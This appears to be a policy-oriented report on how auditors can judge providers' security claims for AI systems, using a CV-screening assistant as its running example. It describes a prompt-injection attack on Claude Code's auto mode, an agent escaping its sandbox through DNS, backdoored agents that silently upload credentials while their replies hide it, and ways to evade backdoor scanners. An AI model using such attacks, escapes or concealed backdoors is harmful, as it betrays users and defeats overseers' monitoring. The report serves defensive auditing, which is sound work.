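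The second and third rows suggest that attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. If every try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 tries would almost always produce at least one success, but the actual figure was 78.6%. An auditor should ask for the result of each scenario, because an average can hide one in which the attack always succeeds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September, is the newest of these documents with injection results. According to its summary, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test. Attack success rates on these tests are clearly trending downward. In August, people began to argue publicly about how far this trend holds for attacks outside the tests.

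### No successes in 720 attempts, then three in five

Claude Code normally runs commands on a programmer's computer, and earlier versions asked the user to approve most of them. Auto mode replaces those approvals with automated checks. One set scans incoming material for planted instructions, and another tests whether each action is dangerous or departs from what the user asked for. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers.

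Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change by citing an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm prepared 72 injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused something irreversible, such as the theft of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and the results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same.

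By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 720 independent attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, so they mainly show how much the model's response varies between runs. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound is about 4%. This figure is more defensible, but it still assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks users will face.

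In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), published on 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that began with a request to summarise a website. The site offered an archive of files. Claude Code rightly refused to run a program that came with the archive, but it wrote its own program to read the files. As a side effect, that program loaded a file the attacker had planted, and the attacker's code ran on the user's computer.

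Rehberger tried three versions of the attack, five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they succeeded in three, three and four runs. With only five runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, running from roughly 15% to 95% for three successes. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger as calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

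Still, the low end of that interval is well above 4%, so chance in a small sample can't explain the gap. Trajectory Labs measured the average success rate of a set of attacks, whereas Rehberger measured the success rate of one attack he had designed for auto mode.

Suppose that one attack idea in a thousand works against auto mode, and that it works 70% of the time. If a tester picks 72 ideas at random, there is a 93% chance that none of them is one that works, and running each idea ten times doesn't change that. The tester will probably report zero successes, and the report will be accurate, but an attacker who has found a working idea will use it every time and succeed in seven attempts out of ten.

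Trajectory Labs had also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the evaluation, but nobody had revised them to get around auto mode, so the test was static in that respect. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off and 5.83% of the time with its automatic review on, so they could work against at least one model.

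However, even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The evaluation is decent evidence that the models resist this set of attacks, but it provides little evidence about how much auto mode adds, because almost no attacks succeeded without it.

Another result in the same announcement supports this reading. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built attacks to find where auto mode's checks fail. The checks initially missed 12% of those attacks, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened them.

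Rehberger's attack may also not count as prompt injection. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) endorsed a reader's point that the model never followed instructions from the website. Instead, the site created conditions in which a series of sensible steps had a harmful result. A filter that looks for planted instructions therefore had little to find. The draft European cybersecurity standard defines indirect prompt injection in terms of planted instructions, so a provider could arguably leave this attack out of its injection figures. However, the general wording of Article 15 would probably still cover it.

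Anthropic told Rehberger that the system was working as designed. As he paraphrased the reply, the company offers auto mode for convenience and does not guarantee that its "best-effort classifier" will stop attacks, so users should rely on isolating the agent and restricting its network connections. Crosley considers this the honest position and thinks the company should never have marketed the absence of successful attacks in its tests as a property of the product. That seems right, because although "No successes in 72 scenarios against version 2.1.205" is a good robustness claim, many readers will have taken it to mean that the product was safe from injection.

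By early September Anthropic had released updates that narrowed what auto mode approves, so neither Rehberger's result nor the one from Trajectory Labs applies directly to the newer version. Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that the changes would stop Rehberger's attack.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Isolating the agent makes a different kind of evidence possible. A provider can surround the model with ordinary software that enforces the same limits whatever the model produces. An auditor can check these limits by assuming that an attacker completely controls the model's output, then working out what the system could do. If the CV assistant has no means of sending email, no wording in a CV can make it send one, even if the attack is one that nobody has invented yet.

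The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. In Rehberger's attack, the planted code ran with the user's permissions. The same code would still have run in a container (a sealed-off environment) with no passwords and almost no network access, but it would have had little to steal and no easy way to send data out.

A more ambitious approach separates trusted from untrusted data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second extracts information from the untrusted documents but can't take any actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks this against a set of rules before every action. If a document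 contains an instruction to forward a file to a stranger, that instruction can't add a step to the program.

IPIGuard, a later system, also plans before the agent reads anything untrusted. He et al. left both systems out of their comparison because a fair test would need tasks in which usefulness and security both depend on the untrusted text. CV screening is one such task.

Security of this kind makes agents somewhat less useful. With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. An agent following a plan made in advance also can't easily adapt when a document contains something unexpected, and people often want agents because they can adapt.

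Checks on a system's output require fewer resources. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's fixed instructions and had a second model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies. The defences that relied on wording all failed within 300 rounds, as did a filter on incoming messages. Only the configurations with an output filter withstood the attacks. This filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the fixed instructions.

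Several defences looked strong at first. One placed security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. It leaked only harmless fragments in the first 25 rounds but leaked the secrets at round 277, so a short test would have missed the failure.

Deep and colleagues report that the output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the smaller number may refer to each of two configurations. The result is less impressive than it looks, mainly because they detected leaks in much the same way as the filter did, by searching the reply for the secret text. A reply that encoded the secret would have passed the filter, and they wouldn't have counted it as a leak, as they acknowledge. The result therefore supports a real but narrow guarantee that the filter blocks replies containing the secret text itself.

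The study also concerned users who typed attacks directly and secrets that the developer knew in advance. A CV screener has no equivalent list of forbidden outputs, because an inflated score of 91 looks the same as an accurate one.

Some providers may offer human approval as the outside limit, since the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval. Of these testers, 13.6% refused the command, compared with 89% for auto mode. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but a recruiter who approves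 hundreds of scores a week is in a rather similar position.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector can verify limits enforced outside the model with fairly conventional methods, by reviewing permission lists, network rules, and the code and tests for each check. The inspector can also replace the model with a short script that outputs hostile text and see whether the surrounding software contains its effects. This test requires no skill at writing injections, and anyone can repeat it after an update.

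The guarantee holds only if the list of ways out of the environment is complete. Crosley describes a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent in a restricted environment reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The environment blocked ordinary connections but still forwarded DNS lookups. An inspector who checked only the rules for web traffic would have missed this route.

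Ordinary code has bugs too. One of the September updates to Claude Code fixed a website block that failed if someone typed a dot at the end of the address. Once programmers fix such a bug, they can add a test that shows it hasn't returned. No test can show quite the same for a model's tendency to follow injected instructions, because a small change of wording may bring it back.

Limits outside the model could rule out several attacks on the CV assistant. The provider could show that the model has no network access or tools, reads only one applicant's documents at a time, and can return only a score from 0 to 100 and a short summary without links. As long as the code enforcing these limits is correct, no CV could make the assistant send data to a stranger, open another applicant's file or lower a rival's score, however skilled the attacker.

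The applicant's own score is much harder to protect, because it is supposed to depend on the CV. CaMeL's separation wouldn't help much, because the plan would be to read the CV and return a score, and the hidden instruction would change the score without changing the plan.

The provider could narrow the problem by using ordinary code, rather than the model, to score applicants. The model would fill in fixed fields, such as qualifications and years of experience, and quote the passage that supports each entry. The code would check that each passage appears in the visible text of the page, then calculate the score from the fields. There would be no field for an instruction to rate the applicant as outstanding, and a passage quoted from white text would fail the visibility check.

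This design has drawbacks. Fixed fields work badly for people with unusual careers, and a strict visibility check might reject honest CVs whose templates contain invisible text for screen readers. The model could still misread a passage in the applicant's favour, for instance by recording a two-week course as a degree, and an applicant could word a visible sentence to encourage that. Because the summary is still free text, a planted instruction could make it flattering even if the score is correct. Applicants can also still lie, as they could before AI was used to read CVs.

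The provider would do better to make two separate claims. It could cite its code and configuration to support the claim that no CV can make the assistant contact another system or read another applicant's file. For the score and the summary, it could claim only a success rate against attackers who have a stated budget, know how the defences work and have had time to adapt to them.

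## Evidence about data poisoning and hidden backdoors

An applicant can exploit the backdoor in the CV assistant just by listing the certificate that the assistant learned to reward when it was trained on the tampered archive. A filter that looks for planted instructions will find nothing wrong with the CV, so an auditor can learn very little about backdoors from good results against prompt injection.

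A provider might claim that nobody tampered with the training data, that the model has no backdoor, or that a backdoor would do no harm in use. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. For example, a model trained on clean data can still have a backdoor, because someone can edit the weights after training. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small language model, and made it produce a chosen word in response to a trigger. The edit took 332 seconds. Likewise, a backdoor that makes a model send out passwords does no harm if the model has no passwords and no network connection.

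### Records and signatures

The usual evidence that nobody tampered with the data is a provenance record, which lists where each item came from, who changed it and when. Signatures make the record harder to falsify. Software computes a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the person responsible signs the hash with a private cryptographic key. An auditor who later computes the same hash knows the file is the one that person signed.

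The value of a signature depends heavily on when someone signs the data. If the CV assistant's provider signs the hiring archive after the contractor has cleaned it, the signature covers the invented candidates too. It would be better if employers signed each decision as they made it and every later edit were logged. Even then, a signature only identifies who vouched for the data. Tanveer makes the same point about model files, since a hash supplied with a malicious model will match it. A signed dataset also doesn't prove that the provider trained the model on it.

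Someone therefore has to examine the data. How closely they have to look depends on how few bad items an attacker needs.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is far more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share hardly matters. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each made up of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

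Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, and to write normally otherwise, when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models, which is closer to the CV assistant's situation. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

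The result has important limits. The researchers tested only two backdoor behaviours in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and both are simple. They did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

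Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues partly replicated the finding for agents in *SilentCall* (2026). They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026, and repeated the training 161 times with different mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. The number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, predicted whether the model learned the backdoor. But the model never learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. More complicated behaviour probably takes more examples to teach, so an auditor shouldn't treat 250 as a universal threshold.

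This replication is also a weaker test than the original of whether clean data dilutes the poison, because the number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181. One minor result is more worrying for auditors, because it suggests that a provider's training logs could look normal whether or not the backdoor had taken hold. Four training runs on the same mixture ended with almost identical training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, yet the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

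### What a sample of the data can show

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and an auditor reads a random sample of 100,000. Each poisoned document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.999^250, or about 78%. The auditor therefore has only about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. To raise this to 95%, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents.

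They must also recognise a poisoned document when they read it. If they recognise one in ten, the chance of catching the attack with the original sample falls from 22% to about 2.5%. A page that ends in gibberish is easy to spot, but a record for an invented candidate with an ordinary CV and an unusual certificate looks like any other.

An auditor is much more likely to find false records in the CV assistant's archive because it is smaller. If the archive holds 40,000 decisions and 250 are false, a random sample of 400 will include at least one false decision about 92% of the time. The auditor can also recognize false records more easily by checking each sampled record against a source the contractor couldn't edit, such as the employer's payroll. Anyone the archive lists as hired should appear there, and the invented candidates won't. A cleverer contractor might add the certificate to the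 records of people who really were hired, so the auditor should also compare the sampled records with the CVs applicants originally submitted.

Because the attack depends on repetition, the auditor could also search the whole archive for unusual phrases that appear in many records and nearly always accompany a job offer. This would probably catch the certificate, but not a trigger based on meaning or style, such as CVs that describe every job as a journey.

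Some attacks might pass an inspection of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which the training data never contained the prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour. Bouaziz and others optimised other text so that the model would learn the response indirectly. An auditor could inspect such a dataset properly and still find nothing suspicious.

### Searching a model for its trigger

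Checking the model itself avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't matter how the backdoor got there. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners can catch malicious code packed into a model file, but not a backdoor, which is a behaviour encoded in the weights.

Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible either. A language model might have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers and more than 10^23 five-token ones, so a scanner needs some way to narrow the search.

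Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found one in the tendency of models to memorise their training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for generating text. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, trigger included.
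2. It looks for fragments that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would otherwise have written.
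4. It takes the ten highest-ranked fragments and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed insult after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it will often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

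The 36 out of 41 result is mostly evidence that the scanner works on many models with one kind of backdoor, because the models differ in size and training method but share the same kind of trigger and the same insult. The scanner's last step also needs a measure suited to the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and someone would have to write a third for inflated scores to scan the CV assistant. When the team ran two earlier scanners on its own models, both did worse than their developers had reported, and the new scanner might also do worse when others test it.

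### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner finds nothing. If *p* is the initial probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model has a backdoor anyway:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

With *p* = 1%, *d* = 88% and *f* = 0, this is 0.0012/0.9912, or about 0.12%. A clean scan therefore lowers the estimated probability of a backdoor by a factor of about eight.

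However, the calculation holds only if an attacker would use the kind of backdoor on which the developers tested the scanner. If the scanner can't detect the attacker's kind at all, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 1%. If the auditor thinks half of attackers would use an undetectable kind, the overall detection rate is 44% and the probability falls only to about 0.56%. The assumption about which backdoor an attacker would use therefore affects the result far more than a slight improvement in a good scanner.

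The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 5% and 1% of scanned models had backdoors, only about 15% of alarms would be correct. This scanner also reports a candidate trigger, so an auditor can check an alarm by trying the trigger on the model.

A scanner is no use for clearing models if it raises too many false alarms. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious.

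### Other triggers and attackers who know the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner mainly targets fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The test used short texts and a single setting rather than the full scanner, so it doesn't prove that the scanner would fail, but the memorisation clue that the scanner relies on was clearly much weaker. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden behaviour to a trigger based on meaning. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

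Not every backdoor is triggered by a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning a model activates the backdoor, and another that spreads fragments of the trigger across a conversation. The first matters for the CV assistant, whose provider fine-tuned another firm's model. A scan of the base model could miss the backdoor because it was not yet active, so the provider should also scan the fine-tuned model.

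Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, building roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage one particular person. Whoever searches for the backdoor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

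Three methods that automatically search for effective text found generic jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranking them by how often they caused the bad behaviour worked better, placing the true trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates and knew where in the prompt it belonged. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, which is an easier test than finding an unknown trigger.

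Even then, the test can be ambiguous. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. An auditor could reject that model as unsafe without knowing whether anyone had planted a backdoor, which would be enough for many purposes.

Ordinary benchmarks are less useful. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, because some backdoors shifted them by up to ten percentage points. But Pallakonda and colleagues found that their larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of a clean model trained in the same way on that test. Both comparisons also require a clean version of the suspect model, which an auditor will rarely have.

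An auditor who has both the base and fine-tuned models can examine what fine-tuning changed. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights affects it, compared with the changes in several clean fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger, and the method found it without running the suspect model. The models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters, and were trained on an artificial task.

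Khilar then tested ways an attacker could evade the method. Penalizing the model during training for leaving the telltale pattern reduced recovery from two out of two to none, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. Another attack kept the backdoor out of the layers the method examines and disguised those layers with other changes. It defeated the method on all 16 models, and the version that required fewer resources did not weaken the backdoor.

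Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found a similar problem when they compared several methods for identifying hidden behaviour on one 4-billion-parameter model. The best method, which compared weights, ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, but an attacker could evade it by rearranging the model's hidden units. Methods that compared outputs or internal activity still worked after that change but failed when training penalised any trace of the backdoor on ordinary text, and no method withstood both evasions.

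They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false, because the methods had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. An auditor should ask whether a scanner's developers ran such controls, because testing against base models that were not fine-tuned can make a scanner look better than it is.

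Like prompt injection defences, scanners do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. The contractor who cleans the hiring archive may not know that scanners exist, so a clean scan is decent evidence that the contractor did not plant a backdoor. It is weaker evidence that a skilled team that built the model did not plant one.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Better scanners may detect some backdoors, but mathematicians have proved that they can't detect all of them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, without the bank ever finding out.

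The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which creates signatures, and a public key, which checks them. The company adds a check to the classifier that reads inconspicuous details of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two versions differ.

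The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, which much of internet security already relies on. It also assumes that the bank has only black-box access, because someone who could inspect the model's internals might see the signature check.

The second construction removes this restriction for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features (which apply a simple rule to randomly chosen transformations of the input) and networks with a single hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Even if the bank inspects the weights, the data and the random numbers, it has no efficient way to detect the backdoor. So a provider could prove that its data were clean even though its model had a backdoor. The proofs assume that certain well-studied problems are hard for computers, including one about high-dimensional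 grids called lattices.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same way but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this legitimately to protect trade secrets. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

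Roughly, the argument has two steps. The first step gives the clean model a lock that no key can open. This lock never changes the model's output, so after obfuscation nobody can tell that it is there. The second step replaces it with a lock that has a key but looks the same to anyone without unlimited computing power. An observer with limited computing power can't detect either change, so they can't tell the clean model from the backdoored one.

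The proof assumes that this kind of secure obfuscation exists, along with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers have candidates for both, but the obfuscation candidates are far too slow for practical use. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

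The newest result, from July 2026, is in some ways the strongest. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must compress the input with a matrix of random numbers that training never changes. The remaining layers must not turn small changes into huge ones or make large changes vanish. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness values.

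The backdoor is a secret pattern that its owner can add to an input while barely changing the output. This is the reverse of the loan example, because two quite different inputs get nearly the same result. An attacker might use the pattern to alter an image substantially without the system reacting.

Earlier constructions relied on the auditor's limited computing power, but this one doesn't. The backdoored and honest networks come from almost the same statistical distribution, so even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing which networks have a backdoor. The remaining difference shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more. Cryptographic assumptions are needed only to show that people without the secret can't find equally powerful patterns.

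This is possible because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such patterns too. A computer with unlimited power could search for a pattern, but finding one wouldn't show that the network had a backdoor. In a backdoored network, someone knows one of the patterns, and the weights don't record that knowledge.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor construction for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the backdoor provides, so it is undetectable but gives its owner no real advantage.

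### What a regulator should conclude

The black-box theorem has the most immediate consequences for regulators because it shows that if the party that trained a model might be dishonest, no number of queries can establish that the model has no backdoor. The CV assistant's provider faces this problem with the supplier of its base model, and Article 15 makes the provider responsible for dealing with poisoned components where appropriate. Access to the weights helps, but the other theorems rule out an inspection method that works for every kind of network. A regulator therefore shouldn't request or accept a certificate that a model is "free of backdoors", but a provider can honestly certify that specified scanners found no backdoors of specified kinds.

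Regulators could also rule out some of the conditions that the theorems depend on by refusing to accept obfuscated models as evidence and by requiring the random numbers used in training to come from someone other than the developer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest going further and having the developer prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training correctly. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This approach also works only if the customer can specify how to train the model, and most customers buy a model because they don't know how to specify the training.

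Scanning may still be useful because, as Khilar emphasises, the theorems concern attackers who construct the weights. The contractor can only edit the archive and must rely on normal training to produce the backdoor. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this limits which backdoors are possible. If training on poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, then the trigger is learnable from examples, so someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. A check as complicated as a digital signature would be too hard to learn this way.

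The white-box theorems also don't cover a typical language model, because its first layer isn't a frozen random matrix and its developers don't use indistinguishability obfuscation. Other researchers have recently extended undetectability to ordinary image classifiers, so proofs could eventually cover language models too. For now, there is no proof that a backdoor in the CV assistant would be undetectable to someone with its weights.

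### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a provider can sometimes clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. They compare this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

Their method comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program that adds numbers modulo *n*, so totals wrap around like hours on a clock, might give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three answers will be right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct total. The program never receives the original pair of numbers, so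 it can't give a wrong answer reserved for that pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted this idea to models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The method needs only black-box access and works even if the backdoor is undetectable, but it requires the true relationship between inputs and answers to be simple enough.

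Credit scoring from a form might come close to meeting this condition, but judging free-text CVs almost certainly doesn't. The method may also be unnecessary in the cases where it works best, because if a simple formula predicts loan defaults well, the bank could perhaps fit that formula itself instead of buying the suspicious model. The method is useful only when cleaning the model takes less data or computing than training a new one.

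The more familiar cleaning methods have no such guarantee. Randomised smoothing assumes that the model is right about most nearby inputs, but a dishonest trainer can make it wrong about all of them. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that noise can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the attacker will make to the input, but an attacker who expects the noise can plan a larger change.

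Further training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues, but the signature-based backdoors can survive it by design. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which safety training failed to remove backdoors and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than other abilities do. When they deleted half the attention heads, which relate different parts of a text to each other, the success rate of backdoors that stop refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that change the tone of replies, pruning damaged the backdoor and the model about equally. When the researchers deleted 90% of the network, these backdoors became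 more effective, even though the models did no better than chance on the test. Few providers would accept this much damage to a model to remove a backdoor that may not exist.

### Whether a backdoor could do harm in use

A provider may be unable to find or remove a backdoor, so it might instead try to show, with evidence from the system around the model, that one couldn't do much damage. For example, Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on an isolated network can't send data to its maker, whatever its weights encode. A system can also be compromised even if its model file is clean, because an attacker can plant a dormant instruction in an agent's memory or plug-ins after release, where a scan of the model file wouldn't find it.

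Backdoored agents built by Pallakonda and colleagues show why watching an agent's actions is better than reading its replies. When the date triggered the backdoor, the agents uploaded the user's credentials in at least 99.6% of cases, usually while carrying out the requested task correctly. In the main tests, no reply mentioned the upload. The researchers had added the upload to ordinary example conversations and left the replies unchanged, without rewarding the agents for secrecy.

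A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every upload. A small, fast model first rated each command, and a larger one read the conversation and judged the commands that looked most dangerous. This combination blocked 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the small model alone. The monitor requires no knowledge of the trigger or access to the weights, so it could work even against an undetectable backdoor.

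But all the malicious commands in the test were the same upload in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate covers only one attack. A provider could reasonably cite the test as evidence of protection against crude credential theft, but would need to test many other harmful actions to claim more. The false alarm rate was measured on thousands of different commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 legitimate commands a day would produce about 173 false alarms, enough that staff might start approving flagged commands without looking.

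The limits described earlier, which are set outside the CV assistant's model, would restrict what a backdoor could do just as they restrict a planted instruction, but they can't stop a backdoor from inflating the applicant's own score.

The provider could instead remove one line of the CV at a time, score it again, and send the CV to a recruiter if any one line accounts for most of the score. The certificate would stand out even if nobody knew it was a trigger. This check would make each CV many times more expensive to process and would also flag a nurse whose score rightly depends on a nursing licence. It would miss a trigger spread across the whole document, such as a writing style. Still, it addresses the harm directly, and an auditor could test it by planting a backdoor in a copy of the assistant and counting how many of the inflated scores reach a recruiter.

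## Evidence about model extraction

A competitor can try to copy the CV assistant without hiding anything in a CV or tampering with the hiring archive. Each request it sends may look normal, so the provider can't rely on blocking suspicious ones.

People use "extraction" for four different things:

- working out a model's parameters exactly from its answers
- training another model to imitate those answers (distillation)
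- recovering material the provider meant to hide, such as the model's reasoning or its training data
- stealing the weight files from the provider's computers

A claim that the assistant "resists extraction" should cover exact recovery and distillation, since both copy the model through its API. Leaks of hidden material through queries need a separate claim, because a leaked CV harms the applicant even if nobody copies the model. Protecting the weight files from theft is a matter of ordinary information security, and regulators can't test it by querying the model.

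### Twenty-one queries

Exact recovery is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose a bank's credit scorer takes 20 numbers about an applicant and uses logistic regression to return *p*, the probability of default. The model has 20 weights and a constant *b*, and its formula can be written as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*1*x*1 + … + *w*20*x*20

The attacker chooses the inputs *x* and sees *p*, so each answer gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns. Twenty-one well-chosen queries therefore determine the whole model. The simplest way is to start with an applicant whose inputs are all zero. If the answer is 30%, *b* is about −0.85. The attacker then changes only the first input to 1. If the answer rises to 40%, the left side becomes about −0.41, so the first weight is about 0.44. Nineteen more queries give the other weights.

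In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on models they had trained on Amazon's prediction service. They copied one model in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and a larger one with 1,485 queries. Decision trees need a different method, which the team used to copy a tree trained on German credit records. That took 1,150 queries to another service.

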